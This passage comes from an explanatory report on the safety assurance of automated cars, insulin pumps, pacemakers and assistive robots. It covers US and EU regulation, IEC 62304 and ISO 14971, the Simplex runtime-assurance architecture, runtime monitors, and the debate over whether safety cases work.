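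A plan on GlobalAutoRegs includes at least two more rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

### FDA review by risk

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as simple aids for eating or dressing, need no review before sale. For most Class II devices, the manufacturer has to show that a new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If the new product uses different technology, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the existing one and raises no different questions of safety. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, including implanted pacemakers, and requires evidence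 that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

Regulators judge equivalence by comparing a new device with an older one, so if the older device has an undiscovered fault, the new one can share it and still pass. The FDA reduces this risk by setting special requirements for many types of Class II device.

A moderate-risk device with no existing equivalent can enter Class II by a separate route. The FDA used this route in December 2019 for Control-IQ, the insulin-dosing software in the trial by Brown and colleagues. The agency required clinical data and evidence that the software communicates reliably with other companies' sensors and pumps. Manufacturers can now use Control-IQ as the comparison for later products.

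### Agreed changes to learning software

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves as engineers retrain it on new data. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In guidance issued in 2024 for AI-enabled software, the FDA recommends that such a plan contain three parts:

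- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the method for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

Suppose a neural network predicts low glucose half an hour ahead. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it twice a year and release any new version that misses no more than 2 per cent of low-glucose episodes in a fixed set of patient records. The manufacturer would need a new review before using the network to control insulin doses, because the plan does not cover that use.

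As with a perception contract, a proof about the dosing algorithm could remain valid after every update if it depended only on an agreed bound on the network's errors. The plan would have to limit the largest errors, because a network with a low average error can still be badly wrong about one patient. The fixed records also have to resemble the people who use the device. After enough retraining, engineers may simply have tuned the network to those records.

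### The FDA's request for a safety case

With infusion pumps, the FDA comes closest to asking for the kind of argument that the UN now requires for automated driving. From 2005 to 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Many of the problems came from software faults, confusing controls, or mechanical and electrical failures.

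In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case covering the pump's whole life, its users and its surroundings, as well as the final tests. The manufacturer has to explain why its evidence shows that it has dealt with each hazard, so a reviewer can challenge a missing step in the reasoning as well as a missing test result.

A model-checking result, such as Kim and colleagues' proof about their pump's self-test, can support one claim in such a case. The guidance is not binding and does not require proof for any claim.

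### Device rules in the European Union

The EU Medical Device Regulation uses four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Notified bodies assess devices in the upper three classes and some in the lowest. Class III includes closed-loop systems that use their own measurements to determine treatment, such as automated insulin delivery systems, but the FDA placed Control-IQ, one such system, in Class II. The evidence required differs less than these classifications suggest, because the FDA also demanded clinical data.

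The regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, with risk management, verification and validation. It does not specify how much verification is enough. Manufacturers must also collect evidence after a device is sold and update their assessment of its benefits and risks.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical devices that contain AI and need assessment by a notified body. These include rules on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The duties were due to apply from August 2027, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI.

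Until then, manufacturers still have to satisfy the device regulation, so AI in insulin pumps remains regulated. The delay postpones the more specific requirements on data and robustness. For cars, the AI Act leaves most requirements to vehicle law.

### Software and risk standards

US and European regulators accept compliance with IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 as evidence of how a company developed its device. Neither standard sets a maximum failure rate for the device.

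IEC 62304 divides software into three safety classes. Software is in Class A if its failure cannot create an unacceptable risk, Class B if its failure could cause a minor injury, and Class C if its failure could cause death or serious injury. Engineers must document and check more of the design in the higher classes. When they choose the class, they must assume the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a programming fault in advance. This rules out the kind of estimate that the Therac-25's manufacturer relied on.

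Protection outside the software can lower the software's safety class. For example, a hardware interlock like the one on the Therac-20 would reduce the harm a software fault could do. A manufacturer that relies on software alone therefore has more work to do, but even in Class C, IEC 62304 allows reviews and tests instead of proof.

ISO 14971 covers the risks of the whole device. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, and decide which risks to reduce. They should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and instructions only after that. In an insulin pump, for example, a small reservoir limits the largest possible overdose by design, an alarm is a protective measure, and the manual provides warnings and instructions.

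ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that each risk control measure is present and effective. A proof that an infusion pump's software never exceeds a maximum dose can show that the limit is present, but whether the limit prevents harm is a medical question. The standard also lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, within the limits of the law, so two companies could follow it correctly and disagree about whether the same pump's risks are acceptable.

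### When an assistive robot is a medical device

How regulators classify a robot depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer states. In the EU, a machine is a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat, alleviate or compensate for a disease, injury or disability. An arm sold to feed people who cannot lift a fork meets this definition, but the same arm sold to stir soup in a restaurant does not. An exoskeleton that helps a paralysed person walk is a medical device, while one that supports a warehouse worker's back is usually work equipment.

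In the United States, a device's regulation also depends on its intended use. Powered exoskeletons for people with paralysis are Class II devices and must meet requirements for clinical testing and training. Simple eating aids are exempt from review, but a feeding robot could lose that exemption if it used fundamentally different technology.

Robots that are not medical devices come under general product and machinery law, and manufacturers often use standards to show that they comply. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers non-medical personal care robots of three types: mobile servants, machines that assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. It states that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury, so designers have to justify their own limits.

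The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the workplaces around them. It incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, including the methods for keeping a robot at a safe distance or limiting the force and pressure of contact. Manufacturers can use these methods to specify limits that a system such as SARA shield then provably enforces. But the standard is not meant for healthcare robots or aids for people with disabilities, and its contact limits assume healthy adult workers.

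A separate standard, IEC 80601-2-78, applies to medical robots that support rehabilitation or compensate for lost movement, including many exoskeletons. A company developing a feeding arm can use the contact tests from ISO 10218, but that standard sets no limit for a fork inside the mouth, so the company has to establish one and defend it in the risk analysis.

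## How designers combine proofs, monitoring and tests in a safety case

No single proof, test or trial covers a whole car, insulin pump or feeding arm. But designers can build the machine so that a small, proved part protects people from errors in the rest, and add software that checks the proof's assumptions during use. They then explain in a safety case how all the evidence supports the claim that the product is acceptably safe.

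### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues introduced the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It lets engineers use a capable controller that nobody has verified. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe its three parts: an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The machine repeats these steps many times a second:

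1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out every state the machine could be in at the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If the backup could keep the machine safe from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. A machine can be outside this region before anything has gone visibly wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

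In an invented example, a powered wheelchair is heading for the top of a staircase at 2 metres per second. Its backup controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop the wheelchair. The decision module checks ten times a second. If the advanced controller proposes holding the speed, the wheelchair will travel 0.2 metres before the next check, so it needs 1.2 metres in total to stop. At 1.25 metres from the stairs, the decision module allows the command. At the next check only 1.05 metres remain, so the backup takes over and stops the wheelchair 5 centimetres from the edge. A command to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared would have triggered the backup one check earlier, because the wheelchair would have needed 1.31 metres.

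Five centimetres is enough only if the wheelchair knows its position exactly. To rely on the switch, engineers have to prove four things:

- The backup keeps the machine safe from every state in the recoverable region, with the brakes or motors the machine really has.
- The decision module rejects every command that could take the machine out of that region before the next check, allowing for delays and measurement errors.
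- The backup and the decision module run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them, and the guarantee then fails even though both programs are correct.
- The backup returns control only when the advanced controller's next command is safe. Phan and colleagues also simulate the advanced controller some way ahead before the switch back, so that control doesn't jump to and fro.

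Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) designed hardware and software together so that protection continues even if the operating system or the main processor fails (*The System-Level Simplex Architecture for Improved Real-Time Embedded System Safety*). They applied the design to a pacemaker and to balancing an upright pendulum, a standard laboratory problem.

These proofs don't cover the advanced controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating them. Hobbs and colleagues still warn against using the method as a substitute for some confidence in that controller. Few people would want to ride in a wheelchair whose backup brakes hard every few minutes, even if it is safe.

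The way engineers train a neural network alongside a backup can also affect whether the network later issues unrecoverable commands. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum and tested each from 1,000 starting positions. In one method, the backup replaced every unrecoverable command during training, and the network learned from the replacement. These networks issued unrecoverable commands in every test run. Networks that were instead penalized for each such command issued none.

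The recoverable region is often hard to calculate. The backup takes over too often if engineers underestimate the region and too late if they overestimate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats finding a switching rule that is both safe and good for performance as the critical difficulty. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid part of the problem by checking the backup's commands while the system runs instead of verifying the backup in advance. The fail-safe manoeuvres in online verification of cars use much the same idea.

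### An unconscious pilot

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a working system of this kind, in which the pilot is the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic warning and repeated radio calls from the instructor had no effect. The collision-avoidance system then detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

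The rescue shows why a backup that acts can succeed where a warning fails, although one rescue doesn't prove that the switch always comes in time. Level 2 driving reverses these roles, because the software drives and the human is the backup. Engineers cannot verify a human backup, and more than a quarter of the drivers in the test-track study crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Carmakers are also starting to put two controllers in the car. NVIDIA says its driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an AI system for the main driving task, alongside a conventional safety system that adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". Such a design offers the guarantee of Simplex only if a verified rule decides when the conventional system overrides the AI.

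### A safe state for each device

The F-16's backup works because the sky above the aircraft is usually empty. Every backup needs a state that it can reach and then maintain safely, and for machines near people, switching off often does not provide one.

A backup system can stop the car, but a stationary car in a live lane can be dangerous, as the two deaths in October 2025 show. A better backup steers to the hard shoulder. To do that, it must still detect the lane and other traffic, so it cannot depend entirely on the camera whose failure made it take over. If there is no shoulder, slowing down with the hazard lights on may be safer than stopping, at least until the car reaches an exit.

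An insulin pump can suspend delivery, which is what the backup does in Phan and colleagues' test of Simplex on a simulated patient. Insulin that is already under the skin keeps working, though, so the decision module has to refuse a dangerous dose before the pump delivers it. Ignoring food and the glucose that the liver releases, the largest further dose that keeps glucose at 70 mg/dl or above is

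(*G* − 70)/*S* − *I*,

where *G* is the current glucose level, *S* is how far one unit of insulin lowers it, and *I* is the number of units still to act. Suppose that *G* is 150, *S* is 50 and *I* is 1. The limit is 0.6 units, or 0.4 if the sensor may be reading 10 mg/dl too high. If exercise has raised *S* to 80, that possible error makes the result negative. The patient may then be heading below 70 even with the pump off, and only sugar or another treatment can prevent it. The suspension must also end before the lack of insulin becomes dangerous, so the pump needs a second fallback, such as a preset background rate with an alarm.

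A pacemaker can't safely be turned off if the patient's heart won't beat fast enough without it. Its backup could be the one-second timer described earlier. The patient would lose the coordination between the heart's upper and lower chambers and might feel tired or faint, but the heart would keep beating. The timer would need its own power and circuitry to survive a fault in the main processor.

An exoskeleton is harder to protect, because a walking person is out of balance for part of every step. The wearer's knees may buckle if the motors lose power, and the wearer may topple over if the motors lock halfway through a step. The backup has to finish the step, bring both feet to the ground and hold the joints until the wearer can sit down. Its success depends on the wearer's crutches, strength and movements, which nobody can fully specify. The American home trial required a trained companion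 to be present, who provided part of the backup that the machine lacked.

### Checking assumptions during use

If the real system may depart from the model behind a proof, engineers can widen the model, as Hobbs and colleagues suggest, for example by assuming that every road is wet. But the car will then always drive as if it were raining. Or they can use a runtime monitor and change the machine's behaviour only when an assumption fails:

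| Assumption | Signs a monitor can check | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The glucose sensor's error is within its bound | Lost signals, impossible jumps, disagreement with a finger-prick test | Return to a preset insulin rate and ask for a blood test |
| The camera sees far enough ahead | Low contrast, missing lane markings, disagreement with radar | Slow down, then hand over or leave the road |
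| The tyres grip as well as the proof assumes | Wheel slip, temperature, measured deceleration | Lower the speed and lengthen the following distance |
| The driver is ready to take over | Gaze, hands on the wheel, response to requests | Warn the driver, then bring the car to a safe stop |

The machine can sometimes slow down instead of switching to its backup. On a wet road where the car from the braking example can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared, a view of 60 metres is just enough at 72 km/h. If fog reduces the view to 35 metres, the car can keep the same guarantee by slowing to about 53 km/h. The proof still applies at the lower speed, provided that the monitor measures both the visibility and the grip correctly.

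Monitors can check only signs of these conditions, and the signs can mislead. Drivers may watch the road without being ready to brake, and a glucose sensor may drift slowly without ever producing the impossible jump that a monitor would detect. Independent measurements help, because a fault that affects the camera may leave the radar working.

The monitor also takes time to detect a problem. Waiting for a second suspicious glucose reading reduces false alarms, which makes users less likely to switch the monitor off. But the readings are five minutes apart, and a glucose level falling by 3 mg/dl a minute drops another 15 mg/dl in that time. Designers have to subtract this drop from the safety margin, just as they include the distance a car travels before its driver responds in the stopping distance.

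The parts of a large system also depend on assumptions about each other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a version of Simplex in which each component has a contract that guarantees certain behaviour if the component's inputs meet stated conditions. Software checks these contracts during operation. In a car, this could reveal that the detector has exceeded the error limit in its contract while the planner is still working correctly.

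Designers sometimes don't consider what the machine should do outside its intended conditions. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what takes over when the machine leaves those conditions. The usual answer for Level 2 vehicles is the driver, so designers who rely on the driver need evidence that drivers notice the change in time.

### A small safety case for automated insulin delivery

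Designers start a safety case with a top claim and divide it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each one. The top claim has to name the users and conditions. For a hypothetical insulin system, it might be "Version 1 is acceptably safe for adults with type 1 diabetes who use it at home with the specified sensor and with settings chosen by a clinician." The manufacturer would also have to define "acceptably safe", for example as a rate of severe low glucose no higher than with the patients' previous treatment, and a stated limit on overdoses caused by faults.

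| Sub-claim | Evidence | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The dosing code never exceeds its limit | Proof on the source code | A change to that code, its compiler or its processor |
| B. The pump delivers the commanded dose, and a fault leads to a safe state | Bench tests with blocked tubes, weak batteries and software crashes; field reports | A new motor, battery, phone app or communication method |
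| C. The limit and the dosing algorithm suit the intended patients | Simulator with 300 virtual patients, then a randomised trial | A new algorithm, faster insulin or a new group of users |
| D. Sensor errors stay within the bound, or the monitor detects them in time (**weakest link**) | Comparison with blood samples, tests of the monitor, field monitoring of every production batch | A new sensor, factory process or monitor setting |
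| E. Users can respond to alarms and maintain the pump | Experiments with users, the trial, field monitoring | New alarms, screens or instructions |

Simulators can support sub-claim B as well as C. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou and Ren, 2022) describes a simulator that can introduce faults modelled on recalls and adverse events reported to the FDA. Zhou and Ren used it to reproduce patients' glucose records from a six-month clinical trial. In the simulator, the OpenAPS algorithm kept glucose in the safe region 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the real patients. A reviewer should be wary of such a large improvement, because real people using a different automated system reached only 71 per cent in the randomised trial by Brown and colleagues.

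Sub-claim D is the weakest because the monitor will miss faulty readings that look accurate, and tests before sale cannot cover sensors that the factory has not yet made, such as those from Abbott's faulty production line. Much of the rest of the case also depends on accurate readings.

*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) discusses a way to find such weak points by giving each claim a level of confidence. If engineers are 99 per cent confident of A, 98 of B, 95 of C, 85 of D and 95 of E, and the claims are independent, their confidence in all five together is 74 per cent. Removing all remaining doubt about the proved code would raise this to 75 per cent, while raising D from 85 to 95 would raise it to 83. The company would therefore do better to spend the next month working on sensors than on proofs.

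The ranking is more useful than the totals. The claims are not independent, since a user who ignores alarms will also ignore a warning about the sensor. Graydon and Holloway reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in safety cases and found that some can give implausible results.

The last column of the table shows why an update need not invalidate the whole safety case. If the company retrains the part of the algorithm that predicts meals but doesn't change the code that limits doses, the proof for A still holds. The trial for C used the old predictions, so the company must either show that the results still apply or repeat part of the trial. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) describes assurance as "context-dependent and not once and for all". For example, selling the system for children changes the top claim and reopens at least C and E, even if the code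 stays the same.

### Confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a product is safe tend to focus on evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson made this confirmation bias a central objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). For instance, the insulin system's designers could cite the simulator's 93 per cent as support for sub-claim C without asking why real patients do worse.

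The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, contractors had declared the aircraft safe in a safety case that missed obvious risks. He blamed a culture of "paper safety" and proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind engineers to look for danger.

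Leveson prefers prescribed procedures, and argued on a mailing list for safety engineers in 2014 that a company following a required process doesn't choose what to show the regulator, so confirmation bias cannot arise in the same way. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why the specialists who approve civil aircraft would not have the same bias. A fixed list of tests stops a company from leaving out bad results, but someone still has to write the list and interpret the results. A list written for older insulin pumps would hardly have included a test for a phone app that drains the battery.

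Supporters of safety cases have responded by changing how engineers write them. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact and paperwork exercises are weaknesses of current practice, and proposes a process that looks for ways the system may be unsafe. In a related method, eliminative argumentation, engineers write down every reason they can think of to doubt a claim. Each doubt, known as a defeater, stays in the safety case until evidence removes it, and any that remain count as residual risks. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes this as putting confirmation bias to good use, because the engineer's task is to argue that the system is unsafe. For sub-claim D, an engineer might write "unless a whole batch reads low" or "unless the wearer is lying on the sensor", but the method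 still depends on someone thinking of such doubts.

### UL 4600 and independent review

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous products. Its third edition added self-driving lorries, and it covers products that operate without human supervision (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Level 2 cars are therefore outside its scope, though their makers could borrow its methods. The standard prescribes no overall design process, but manufacturers must keep certain records, such as a log of hazards. Assessors judge whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed.

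UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be a company employee. Koopman, who contributed much of the standard, encourages companies to use an outside body. There is no special certificate, and a company does not have to announce that it complies.

The independent assessor's job is also fairly narrow. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. One of a company's own staff could therefore approve a safety case that is complete and traceable but wrong. Haddon-Cave listed process-only audits among the failings of the Nimrod regime. An outside specialist with the time and authority to challenge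 the technical argument would be a much stronger answer to Leveson.

### Whether safety cases improve decisions

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, say that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. Their judgment carries some weight because all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They point out that few other safety activities have better evidence, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

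Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, made one of the few attempts to measure a benefit of writing such cases. In about three months, four people used eliminative argumentation to write a case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. They recorded 105 possible doubts and classed 102 of them as relevant. CERN's engineers confirmed all 102 and identified six more that the team had missed or misclassified, so the team had correctly identified 94 per cent of the known relevant doubts. Ten of the confirmed doubts did not appear in the public documents the team had used.

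This shows that the method can help experienced people find real doubts at little cost compared with the roughly $200 million protection system. But the 94 per cent excludes any doubts that neither the team nor CERN thought of, and CERN may already have dealt with the ten doubts in internal documents. Three of the four people worked for a company that specialises in such cases. The team studied a system that was already running and did not compare its method with another.

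*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2024) examined a programme in which staff at nine British hospitals wrote safety cases for patient care. Those involved saw potential value in the approach, but some hazards came from problems that even hospital boards could not control. Senior managers also had to choose between fixing risks identified in the safety cases and dealing with problems that had already harmed patients.

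None of these studies compared decisions made with a safety case against decisions made without one. Researchers could do so by giving reviewers the same insulin pump with several planted faults. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would receive a safety case, and the other half the same test results in an ordinary technical file. The researchers would count how many reviewers in each group approved the pump.
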